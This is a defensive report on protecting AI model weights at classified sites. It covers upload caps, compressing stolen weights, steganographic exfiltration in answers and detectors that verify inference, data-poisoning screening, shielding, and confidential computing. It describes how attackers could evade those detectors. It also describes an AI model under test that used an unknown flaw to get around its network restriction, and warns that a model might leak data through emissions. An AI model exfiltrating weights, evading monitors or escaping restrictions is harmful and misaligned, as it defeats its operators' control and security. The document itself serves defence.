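The slowest connection can serve 3,600 people if each reads ten pages of answers a day, which is probably enough for many classified systems. Bursts of requests are a bigger problem than the daily total. A one-page answer takes 2.4 seconds to send, so if 100 analysts ask for a page at the same moment, the last one waits four minutes.

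Text is also the only output that fits comfortably within the cap. A typical generated image of 1.5 megabytes would take 20 minutes at 10 kilobits per second, and ordinary compressed speech needs about 13 times the available bandwidth. An agency can still send satellite images into the center for analysis, because the cap applies only to output. Users who want marked-up images back would need a higher limit, or a way to draw the markings outside the center from a short list of coordinates.

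A cap on uploads suits a classified site better than a commercial service. Ryan Greenblatt made an early detailed case for caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). He gave a 25% chance that a lab could cheaply stop attackers from extracting the weights unless they got past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that the approach would at least be a useful line of defense. He was most uncertain about how much text a lab's best model would produce. Rinberg (2026), in *text compression can help secure model weights*, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A cap high enough for that traffic would delay a thief by about a day. A site with a few thousand cleared users produces a tiny fraction of this traffic, while its model may be just as large.

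### How far thieves can compress a model

The tenfold figure is realistic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) points out that ordinary compression has to leave a model ready to run, but a thief can repair the model later. The paper's method replaces groups of weights with the nearest entries in a small codebook, then retrains the reconstructed model to recover lost performance.

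Compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The compression included retraining, which took about 0.01% of the data used for the original training. At 0.58 bits per parameter, the model scored 48.4%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Tenfold compression of a model that stores each parameter in one byte would leave 0.8 bits per parameter, which is between these two compression levels.

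The paper's figure of up to 100-fold compression has weaker support. It comes from a 70-billion-parameter model, for which the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but did not run full tests of the model's abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the small one, dropping from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits, although it had much less retraining. A state could do far more retraining, so a cautious designer should also check the hundredfold case, which cuts the transfer time at 10 kilobits per second from 25 years to three months.

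Defenders can use compression as well. Greenblatt proposed placing copies of a weaker model, whose theft the owner could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected area. Both copies make the same predictions about the next word, so the connection only has to carry the information needed to correct them. Rinberg reports that a similar technique, using a small model with specialized add-ons, compressed real chatbot conversations to 9% of their original size. At that ratio, a site could cap its connection at about 900 bits per second and still provide the service of a 10-kilobit connection, which would roughly offset a thief's tenfold compression of the weights.

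Rinberg also tried a more extreme method, in which a weak model outside the data center asks a strong model inside it ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. Only the strong model's answers, ten bits in total, have to leave the data center. On harder tests, this closed 7% to 38% of the performance gap between the two models, which is too unreliable for military decisions.

Brown and colleagues tested changes to the weights themselves, with modest results. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's cost by only 3% to 10%. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, failed against an attacker who could mathematically undo the rearrangement. A hidden watermark survived ordinary retraining and took a tenth of a second to compute, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. After a theft,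 the watermark could help an agency identify which site the copy came from.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who filled the whole connection with stolen weights would stop the service, and users would complain within minutes. A patient thief would instead hide the weights in normal-looking answers, for instance by choosing between two equally suitable words to signal a 0 or a 1. Hiding messages in ordinary material like this is called steganography.

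Brown and colleagues calculate how long such a theft would take by multiplying the size of the weights by the compression ratio, then dividing by the amount of hidden data that gets out each day. That daily amount is the output per user, times the number of accounts the thief controls, times the share of output that can hide data. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, they assume that the thief controls up to 200,000 fake accounts and that up to 10% of output can hide data. Their upper figures give these times.

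| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | With 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief has about an 83% chance of finishing the 188-day theft undetected and a 0.25% chance of finishing the 16-year one. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the researchers did not model how heavier traffic might give the thief away. Still, the table strongly supports text-only output. A classified site also has an advantage because a foreign intelligence service cannot open 200,000 accounts there. It would need to collect the answers from compromised machines or people on the receiving side.

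A model's owner can also check its answers for hidden data. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. A second computer with the same model, question and seed should make almost the same choices. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes logging all questions, answers and seeds, and having an isolated server recheck a random sample. Rechecking an answer is faster than generating it because the server can process all the tokens at once.

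Because of small rounding differences between chips, even an uncompromised server sometimes picks a different token than the checking server does. An attacker can hide data in those differences. Rinberg and colleagues therefore counted how many alternative tokens their check would accept at each position and assumed that the attacker exploits them all. On a model with 30 billion parameters, this left less than 0.5% of the output available for hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. The result depends on an uncompromised checking server, a log that nobody can alter and the absence of side channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of answers, and a top-level state would look for weaknesses in all three.

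*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the 2025 check on simulated streams of 250 responses from four models. The study set the check to raise an alarm at the first token it rated dangerous. The check missed every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence over time, so the study tested only one way to use the check.

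The paper's own method adds up weak evidence across whole responses and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. It caught the attacker without the seed in every simulated stream, typically after 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knew the seed did much better by hiding data only where honest differences are common. On one 32-billion-parameter model, the method caught every stream with about 0.026 hidden bits per token, but on a 30-billion-parameter model with a different architecture it caught none, even at 0.03.

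A designer should therefore keep the seed away from the server that runs the model, for example by having a separate machine make the random choice. The false-alarm guarantee holds only while questions resemble those the operators used for calibration. Military users need to watch this condition because analysts' questions will change suddenly at the start of a crisis.

Rechecking can also expose some sabotage, since a tampered server's altered answers won't match the checker's. But if an attacker poisoned the model during training, both machines will produce the same wrong answer. The scheme also adds security risk because it needs another copy of the weights and a complete log of users' queries.

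### What still fits through the cap

At the undetected rate of 0.03 bits per token, stealing the trillion-parameter model's weights would take about 26 trillion tokens of output, even after tenfold compression. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 13 pages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that small secrets can still be stolen at such rates.

A thief who can use the whole 10-kilobit connection can steal the key in a fraction of a second, an analyst's question in about a quarter of a second, and a megabyte of source code, enough to contain an important training method, in 13 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap works if the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and that otherwise the organization needs different controls.

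Some secret model weights are also small. An agency may adapt a public model to classified work with a LoRA, a small set of additional weights trained on the agency's own data. Rinberg puts a typical LoRA at 10 to 200 megabytes, which would take between two hours and two days to copy at 10 kilobits per second. Since anyone can download the public model, a thief who copies the LoRA has the complete adapted model. Merging the additional weights into the full model would not help much, because an intruder could subtract the public weights and copy only the difference. An agency that adapts open models should therefore not rely on a cap to protect what the models learned from its data.

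The site has to limit who and what can reach small secrets. RAND identified 44 ways to attack algorithmic insights. Protection against highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, separate supply chains, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Keys can remain in hardware that never releases them. Questions are harder to protect because they also exist on the analysts' computers, which are outside the cap. Deleting questions soon after answering them would reduce what an intruder can collect, but it conflicts with keeping a full log for later checks.

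The cap also does not prevent misuse inside the center. Greenblatt noted that an attacker could leave the weights in place and secretly run the model on the owner's hardware. He considered this less bad than losing the weights but still potentially a huge problem.

### Training and the flow of data inward

RAND's design covers inference only, and its fixed software would make training very difficult. Training requires constant code changes and huge amounts of incoming data. The SL5 draft allows both but makes them slower. Researchers can write and test code outside the enclave, then submit it for further testing and signing. If a training run fails at night, an engineer cannot simply log in to the enclave and try a fix. Runs will fail often because parts of a large cluster frequently break down.

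Outbound traffic is less of a problem in training than in inference, because a training run has no customers waiting for answers and needs little bandwidth to report its progress. Greenblatt suggested training in a separate data center with even tighter upload limits, then physically carrying the weights to the inference site. An intelligence agency could do this by combining the two public designs, training the model in an SL5-style enclave and running the finished model in a RAND-style center.

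The danger in training comes mostly from incoming data. An attacker who plants a few documents in the training data may be able to make the model misbehave later when its input contains a certain phrase. An outbound cap doesn't prevent this, and neither does an inward-pointing data diode, which lets poisoned data in along with the rest.

Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to go first to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors scan it for poisoned data and for inputs designed to manipulate a model. Data that passes can move inside, while suspicious data goes into quarantine until a person reviews it. The rule applies to text, images, audio, video and code, whatever their intended use. Operators also record which version of the detector checked each item, so they can rescan it when detectors improve.

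There is too much training data for people to review in full. Alibaba trained its 2024 model Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens, roughly 10 billion pages. Human reviewers can look only at what the detectors flag, or a sample of it, so detection depends almost entirely on software. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated adversaries, and that robust detection is an unsolved research problem. They require investment in research in addition to the staging area.

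Until that research succeeds, an agency can reduce its exposure by recording where its data came from and preferring sources that an adversary could not easily have altered. It can also use less outside data, for example by adapting a finished model to its own reports. This leaves far less data to screen than training from scratch, but the agency inherits any flaws in the original model.

### Linking several sites

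One reason to connect sites is that a large training run may need more power than one location can supply. Another is that a military service will want its systems to survive the loss of a building. Thiergart and colleagues allow encrypted links between facilities on the wider SL5 network but prohibit direct network connections between weight enclaves.

Each link needs at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. The first device encrypts the data and the second encrypts it again, so someone who discovers a flaw in one product still has to break the other. NSA recommends the same principle, which it calls the "Rule of Two". The draft sets a minimum certification for commercial devices and notes that government users can get NSA-certified ones, which meet a higher standard. Even encrypted traffic has to run through protected conduits when it leaves a weight enclave's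 secure area.

Two encryptors protect data in transit, but they do not help if an attacker controls a computer at either end. They also make the link less reliable, because a secure encryptor should stop all traffic when something goes wrong, so a fault in either one cuts the connection. The draft leaves open how to provide backups for these devices, as well as the larger question of whether any long-distance connection, even one with several encryptors, can withstand attack by a top-level state.

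Anything too large for the outbound cap must be carried by hand on encrypted disks. This severely restricts ordinary training across several sites, because the sites regularly have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model itself. At 1 megabit per second, a single uncompressed exchange of 8 trillion bits would take 93 days. A courier who makes the trip in four hours delivers the same data at an average of more than 500 megabits per second, but training systems normally exchange updates far more often than that. Thiergart and colleagues offer a speculative workaround in which sites train separately and synchronize once a day by disk, though they admit that distributed training may prove infeasible under their rules.

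The simplest option for a government is to train at a single site with enough power. Inference is easier to spread across sites because each one can run its own copy of the model without exchanging updates. Each site needs to receive a new copy only once per version.

### Whether anyone would use it

RAND says that secure inference centers can be built today with proven technologies. Data diodes, separated networks and formal verification all existed before modern AI, so the claim is credible for the individual parts. But RAND also recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping, so the complete system is still unproven. Thiergart and colleagues are more cautious about one essential part, the chips. They find that commercial accelerators still lack some of the protections SL5 requires, and that new hardware features take years to develop. Both views could be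 right if strict separation around the chips can make up for their weaknesses, but confirming that would take a working prototype.

The greater doubt is whether users will accept such a center. Analysts have become used to AI systems that search the web, open files, run programs and improve every few months. A model with fixed software and no live connections can do much less. If approving each new model takes a year, officers may be working with one clearly worse than the public versions they use at home.

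How much this matters depends on the task. Summarizing a fixed set of intelligence reports works well in a sealed center, because the documents can come in through a diode and only a few pages have to leave. An agent that monitors live sensor data and sends instructions to other systems would be a poor fit. The Navy assistant described earlier falls in between, because officers need quick answers, but mostly in text. Because the lab that supplied the model keeps its own copy of the weights, the Navy would gain most from the parts of the design that protect questions and reports, and less from a very tight cap.

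Military and intelligence agencies also have good reasons to tolerate some inconvenience. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, describes air-gapped AI as a strategic necessity and points to concerns about security, privacy and control over data when organizations use models in the cloud. Military and intelligence staff already work in rooms without phones and on networks without internet access, so they are more likely than a private company's researchers to accept a restricted AI system, as long as it is good enough for the job.

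### Exceptions and shortcuts

If the system is not good enough, people will work around it, most directly by asking for an exception. Suppose the site's cap is 10 kilobits per second, which should protect the weights for 25 years, and the site raises it to 100 megabits per second for one day so that a team can send out a large batch of results. In that day, the connection can carry 8.6 trillion bits, more than the whole trillion-parameter model. With tenfold compression, an attacker already inside would need only 2.2 hours to send the model out.

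Other exceptions to the cap are easier to overlook. Administrators may have a separate connection for maintenance, as the servers' management controllers do, and backup systems copy checkpoints to another building. The cap protects the weights only if it covers all of these routes. Greenblatt recommended counting outgoing data with several independent devices, preferably made with different hardware, and using cables that are physically incapable of high speeds. It is harder to make an exception for such a cable than for a software setting.

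Informal transfers avoid the network entirely. A technician might copy an error log onto a USB stick because the manufacturer needs it to diagnose a fault. Analysts might retype answers into an unclassified document or, when the approved system is slow, ask a commercial chatbot a disguised version of a secret question. People may do these things without bad intentions, but the chatbot question may reveal as much to an adversary as a break-in at the data center would.

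AI models can find exceptions too. OPSWAT, a company that sells data diodes, discusses an incident in which a model under test had no internet access but could fetch software packages through an approved proxy. While trying to solve its assigned problem, and without being told to attack anything, the model used a previously unknown flaw to get around the restriction. OPSWAT has an interest in concluding that software barriers are inadequate, but the incident illustrates how one permitted route can become the weak point. A diode on that route would have blocked traffic in one direction, but the incoming packages would still have needed screening.

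Before construction, designers should find out which large transfers users will need and provide an approved way to make them, such as encrypted disks that two people handle together. Temporary increases in the cap should expire automatically, and the official who accepted the site's risks should see a list of these increases. If the list keeps growing, the cap is too low for the site's work, and the site needs either a different design or fewer tasks.

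## Building the facility

A cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if nobody can carry a disk out of the building, pick up the machines' signals from across the street or hide a transmitter in a wall. American intelligence sites must follow ICD 705 and its supporting standard, ICS 705-1. Their builders use the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) to comply. The SL5 draft adapts the same rules for private labs but is not binding.

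### From the fence to the server hall

Security planning starts before anyone orders materials or signs a construction contract. The site's security manager and the official who will later accredit the site assess the threats, including who occupies the neighboring buildings. A site near the embassy of a country skilled at technical spying may need extra protection.

Next, the planners put at least one layer of security around the SCIF, so that guards are likely to notice intruders before they reach its walls. This is called security in depth. A military base with its own response force or a fenced compound with controlled gates counts as a layer. Such a layer is mandatory overseas and optional inside the United States, where *ICS 705-1* allows lighter construction and slower alarm response for SCIFs that have one.

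The standard SCIF wall is three layers of gypsum wallboard on studs, with sound insulation between them. At an open-storage site with no outer layer of security, the wall also includes steel mesh or plywood. Builders can also choose a vault with eight inches of reinforced concrete. An official who wants to exceed the standard needs a waiver, probably because agencies share SCIFs and want to keep them uniform.

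Each SCIF has one main entrance, and the government specification recommends a vestibule there where practical, mainly to block the view and muffle sound. Thiergart and colleagues require a vestibule at every entry and exit, with two interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person, to stop people from slipping in behind someone with a valid badge. A rack of accelerators won't fit through such a vestibule, so the hall also needs a delivery door. The government rules allow a steel roll-up door if it has an alarm and deadbolts on the inside.

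How fast guards must respond to an alarm depends on how the site stores secret material. In closed storage, staff lock all of it in approved safes when they leave, and guards have 15 minutes to arrive. In open storage, the material stays out when staff leave. Staff can't lock a running cluster in a safe, so an AI hall will almost certainly count as open storage. The SL5 draft gives guards five minutes in that case. The government rule for sites in the United States is also five minutes, or 15 if the site has security in depth.

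Under the overseas rules, the mesh or plywood wall should resist a break-in for five minutes. A site on an American base can combine this lighter wall with a 15-minute response because the outer layers are expected to reveal an intruder early. They are less likely to reveal someone who entered the base with a genuine badge. A trillion-parameter model fits on one large disk, which a thief can pull out of a server in seconds. An AI site should therefore plan for a five-minute response even if its fence allows 15, and encrypt its disks because guards may still arrive too late.

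Government rules require unencrypted intelligence traffic between SCIFs to run through a protected distribution system, meaning hardened or alarmed conduit. As far as possible, all telecommunications cables should enter a SCIF through a single opening, and staff must account for each cable. This is easy in an office with a few dozen lines, but a training cluster split between two buildings could have thousands of fibers running between them, which is a good reason to keep the cluster in one building.

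The SL5 draft divides the site into red zones and black zones. Every system with network access to protected information must be in a red zone, which has full SCIF construction. Black zones have no network path to that information and can hold reception areas, ordinary offices and loading docks. The division is based on secrecy, so designers can put a cooling pump in a black zone, even though an attacker who stopped the pump would also stop the servers in the red zone.

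### How equipment leaks information

Computers give off signals that depend on the data they process. Changing currents in wires and circuits produce radio waves. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an eavesdropper with an ordinary television receiver, an antenna and an amplifier could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from several hundred meters away. The same currents cause small variations on the power line, which someone can measure outside the room. Electronic parts also vibrate slightly as their load changes. In 2013 the researchers Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer recovered an encryption key within an hour from the sound a laptop made while decrypting messages they had chosen.

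Those experiments involved single machines, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of what an eavesdropper could recover from a full AI cluster. The signals from thousands of accelerators running at once may mask one another. But an attacker who already controls a machine could make it transmit deliberately, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might do the same. Such transmissions would bypass the cap on outgoing data. At 100 bits per second, leaking a trillion-parameter model would take about 2,500 years, so emissions mainly threaten keys and other short secrets.

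TEMPEST measures reduce these leaks. Builders put metal shielding around the room, filter the power lines, and ground metal pipes or interrupt them with a non-conducting section. They also ban wireless devices and try to keep potential eavesdroppers at a distance.

Sound gets less attention. SCIF soundproofing is designed to protect conversations, and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center states that it is not meant to defeat deliberate technical interception. If officials declare a server hall a non-discussion area, its doors do not need the usual soundproofing. Fans and pumps may drown out the sounds an attacker could use, but the site should measure whether they do before relying on them.

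Under the government rules, a certified TEMPEST specialist decides whether a SCIF needs radio shielding, based partly on how strong its signals are at the edge of the area the site can inspect. The stricter SL5 draft requires shielding for every red zone. It also requires shielded racks that meet a separate NSA specification, NSA 94-106, for machines in weight enclaves that process protected models. *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* (In Compliance Magazine) describes growing confusion in the industry over what SCIFs require, so a contract should state which specification applies.

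### What 100 decibels means

NSA 94-106 calls for 100 decibels of attenuation at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Every 10 decibels cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten, so 100 decibels would reduce a one-watt signal from inside the rack to a ten-billionth of a watt.

Distance weakens signals too. In open air, a radio signal's power falls with the square of the distance, so cutting the power by a factor of 100 cuts the detection range by a factor of 10. The table applies this rule to a signal that a given receiver could detect 10 kilometers away without shielding. The rule is only a rough guide, especially at low frequencies and very short distances.

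| Shielding | Power cut by a factor of | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 40 decibels | 10 thousand | 100 meters |
| 60 decibels | 1 million | 10 meters |
| 80 decibels | 100 million | 1 meter |
| 100 decibels | 10 billion | 10 centimeters |

With 60 decibels of shielding, an eavesdropper outside a distant fence would pick up nothing in this example, but a receiver hidden in the ceiling above the rack might still pick up a signal. Full shielding matters most if an attacker can get equipment into the building, or if the site is in a city with strangers on the other side of the wall.

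### The conflict with power and cooling

A closed metal box makes good shielding, but an AI rack inside it needs large amounts of power and cooling. One of Nvidia's 2024 racks with 72 accelerators draws about 120 kilowatts, more than ten times as much as a traditional server rack, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. Cooling the rack with air takes about 10 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 10 degrees Celsius. At a moderate speed, that much air needs an opening of about two square meters. Builders can cover the opening with a metal honeycomb whose cells are too narrow for the radio waves to pass through, but the honeycomb resists the airflow.

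Water makes this much easier, because three liters per second carry away the same heat through a pipe about five centimeters wide. Recent AI racks already use liquid for most of their cooling, so the trend toward denser racks partly helps with shielding. But the power filters still have to carry the full electrical load. Components in the largest clusters also fail daily, so technicians would constantly open the shielded doors to make repairs, which would wear out the seals.

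Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding or could meet a lower specification, and whether enclaves for model weights need separate racks, rooms or buildings. One compromise is to divide the shielding between the hall and the racks. Decibels add up, so a hall with 60 and racks with 40 would in theory give 100 against someone outside the building, but only 40 against someone inside the hall. An agency could save the full specification for the few machines that hold encryption keys. It should test one loaded rack before ordering thousands.

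### Controlling the construction

The US embassy in Moscow is the classic example of what an adversary can do during construction. Work on a new office building began in 1979, and the Americans let Soviet workers cast concrete parts off site without American supervision. By 1985 inspectors had found so many listening devices in the structure that the United States stopped the work. American workers later replaced the top two floors with four new ones, using American materials. The building did not open until 2000.

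A 1987 law bars construction of a SCIF at an American diplomatic post until the State Department certifies the project's security. For every SCIF, at home or abroad, the site security manager must write a construction security plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before the agency awards the contract. The plan covers who may enter the site, how guards search people and vehicles, and how the builders protect the drawings.

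The rules for SCIF construction workers and materials are much stricter abroad than in the United States. In the United States, American companies should do the work with American citizens, but permanent residents are also acceptable, and other foreigners can take part with safeguards. Overseas, only workers with security clearances may normally close up and finish the walls, and specially trained technicians watch uncleared workers. When inspectors cannot check an item, such as a sealed part, buyers either pick it at random from a supplier's shelves without revealing what it is for or have it shipped under guard. A guarded shipment cannot be used in the SCIF if its escort loses sight of it.

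Choosing building materials at random, a safeguard used overseas, would not work well for an AI data center. Cleared Americans may pick ordinary materials at random from the stock for the whole building, so that an adversary cannot predict which pieces will end up in the SCIF. Unless they can inspect each piece, they may take at most 25% or 35% of the stock this way, depending on the local threat. The secure area of an AI data center may take up most of the building, so a bugged piece would probably end up in it.

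Most American sites will be in the United States, where builders do not have to follow the rules for overseas construction. No hostile government supplies the workers, as one did for the Moscow embassy. But data center builders increasingly buy power and cooling units as finished modules from distant factories, which creates a risk similar to casting the embassy's concrete out of American inspectors' sight. An agency could apply the overseas rules to the walls of the red zone and any module that passes through them, and use ordinary construction controls elsewhere.

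### Sabotage through power and cooling

A saboteur can disable a cluster without entering its network, for example by stopping its coolant. A 1.4-tonne rack that kept running at 120 kilowatts without coolant would heat up by about 10 degrees Celsius per minute, even if the heat spread evenly. The chips would heat up faster and have to shut down. A saboteur could also attack through the fire suppression or access control systems. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told Bloomberg in *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that people aren't thinking about these systems.

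States have already broken into similar equipment elsewhere. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) recounts how hackers from Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over controllers at a Pennsylvania water utility in 2023 and forced it into manual operation. The Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent ten months inside a small Massachusetts utility that supplies both power and water. *Securing the Stack* also describes how someone who controls a data center's workload could destabilize the grid by making the center's power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts.

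ICD 705 deals with building controls mostly through documentation. A SCIF's records must list every outside connection to these systems, such as remote monitoring, and the measures that protect it. An AI site needs more than documentation, and the safest approach is to have no outside connections and to fit pumps and breakers with simple safety devices that software cannot override. Staff should also practice running the cooling by hand, though they would have much less time to react than the operators of a water plant.

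The SL5 draft does not yet specify how to separate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several red zones share. Sharing these systems saves money, but one act of sabotage could then stop several halls. The power plants that the Army wants on its bases would reduce dependence on the public grid, but each plant's control systems would also need protection.

### The drone strikes on AWS

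On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, objects struck an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates and caused "sparks and fire", according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. About 60 services went down. AWS soon said that drones had directly hit two facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The American Security Project calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI.

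AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate data centers that back one another up. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE at once, so the standard recovery plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Drones hit the Bahrain site again later in March, and a strike in early April took several zones completely offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. Cruise missiles struck Bahrain months later.

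The outage was ongoing in mid-September, more than six months after the first strike. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS had given up on recovering data held only in one UAE zone. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that it had also given up on data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand. AWS was replacing the equipment but gave no completion date. Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy.

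Hardening might have reduced the early damage. AWS reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Thick walls around generators and transformers, a second power route on another side of the building, and compartments that contain fire and water would help against small drones and near misses. They would do little against repeated strikes or cruise missiles. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centers. The equipment that releases heat and brings in power would still have to reach the surface.

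Dispersal was more useful, provided the second site was out of danger. Backups in another zone of the same region were not enough for some customers, and Bahrain was a poor backup site for the UAE because Iran could strike both. A military command should therefore keep a copy of its model beyond the likely reach of the same attack. It can limit the added risk of theft by encrypting the copy, storing it offline, and keeping the key somewhere else. But the copy is useless in a crisis without spare accelerators to run it, and these are expensive to leave idle. The command also needs to practice switching to the backup, which companies have seldom had the chance to do, according to Bloomberg.

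A data center far from the front can still be attacked. In June 2025, Ukraine used trucks to smuggle small drones close to Russian air bases thousands of kilometers from its border, then hit bombers there with the drones. SCIF construction rules do not address such attacks, and a wallboard enclosure offers hardly any protection from explosives. A strike could also give spies a chance to steal data, because emergency crews must be able to enter a burning SCIF and disks may lie in the debris.

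### Retrofit or new building

An agency can convert an existing commercial hall or build a new one. The main advantage of an existing hall is that it already has a power connection. The American Security Project reports an estimate that 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026, and names power as the biggest constraint on construction.

| | Existing commercial hall | New building |
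|---|---|---|
| Power | Already connected | May wait years for a connection |
| Walls | Brick or concrete can often stay | Designed to the standard |
| Shielding | Has to fit around existing pipes, ducts and cables | Part of the design from the start |
| Construction history | Unknown workers and materials | Controlled under a security plan |
| Building controls | Often connected to vendors or a remote operations center | Can be isolated from the beginning |
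| Location | Fixed, perhaps close to a road or other tenants | Chosen for distance and protection |

Public cost figures are scarce. The think tank estimates that American data centers need at least $2 billion in additional cyber and physical defenses by 2030, compared with $500 billion in additional computing capacity. This is a national estimate and doesn't include a price for a shielded AI hall. Public information on construction times is also limited. The Army has set target dates of fiscal 2027 and 2029 for its first two base sites, but these are commercial centers without an announced security standard. Thiergart and colleagues warn that nobody can retrofit SL5 construction at short notice.

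Conversion is easiest where the secure area is small. The Navy's assistant for Secret documents might need only a few dozen racks, which could go inside an existing hall in a new enclosure with its own cooling loop and power filters. Manufacturers sell prefabricated enclosures, but the National Counterintelligence and Security Center warns that these may not meet SCIF standards without modification, despite claims that they do.

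The intelligence agency that wants to train a frontier model has a stronger case for building new. It needs shielding around a very large hall, and in an existing building it cannot easily find a device that someone embedded in the concrete years ago. If power is the obstacle, it could put the new building on a campus that already has a power connection. It would still have to check the old substation and cooling plant, but it would control the walls, the shielding and everything inside them.

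## Protecting the chips, servers and firmware

Physical security does little good if a server starts up with an attacker's software. Encryption can protect model weights on a disk or a cable, but chips cannot yet run a large model on encrypted data at a useful speed, so the weights have to be readable somewhere in the machine. Confidential computing aims to keep that place small by using hardware to set aside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Even an administrator with full control of the operating system should be unable to read the memory inside it.

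Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is a guide to running AI models inside TEEs. A security firm and an AI lab wrote it for companies, so it is only advice for a government site. According to the guide, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, where it is available, with three conditions: the TEE must resist physical attacks, the key to the weights must originate and stay inside it, and auditors must approve its code in advance. No accelerator on sale in 2026 clearly meets the condition on physical attacks.

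### From power-on to the decryption key

NVIDIA burns a private signing key into each of its recent data center GPUs at the factory. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software, firmware or server can read this key, which gives the chip an identity that a thief should not be able to copy.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the checks that run when the power comes on. A root of trust, a small part of the GPU chip that nobody can change after manufacture, checks that NVIDIA signed the firmware. The GPU runs only firmware that passes, and the hardware then locks it against changes until the next reset. Similarly, the server's startup firmware checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system, that program checks the core of the operating system, and the core checks the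 drivers.

In a process called measured boot, the machine also records a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of each piece of code during startup. A signature check stops unapproved code from starting, and the hashes let someone else find out which code started. For example, old firmware with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, but its hash identifies it.

In the next step, attestation, the GPU and the CPU each sign a report of their measurements, and a verifier compares the reports with a list of approved values. If they match, a key server can release the key that decrypts the weights. In the procedure that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its signed report. The key server checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends it back. Someone who intercepts the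 reply cannot decrypt it because the matching private key has never left the TEE.

A successful attestation shows that hardware with a genuine key reported approved software. It does not show that the software is free of flaws, or where the hardware is. If operators retire a flawed program but forget to remove it from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version and obtain the key released to approved software. Attestation typically happens only once, at startup. Thiergart and colleagues want it to continue while the machine runs, with a log that nobody can secretly alter.

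The chain depends on signatures, which attackers have sometimes gotten around. In 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ leaked two NVIDIA certificates that criminals soon used to sign malware, though the certificates were for Windows drivers, not GPU firmware. In 2024 the security firm Binarly found that hundreds of computer models relied on a leaked test key labeled "DO NOT TRUST" for their startup checks. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google discovered in 2025 that AMD processors checked updates to their internal code with an insecure hash, which could let an attacker load a malicious update.

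### Who holds the key

A key server can be in one of three places. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. A separate server controlled by the model owner avoids that risk, but its builders have to implement the attestation checks correctly themselves. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this third option, which is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

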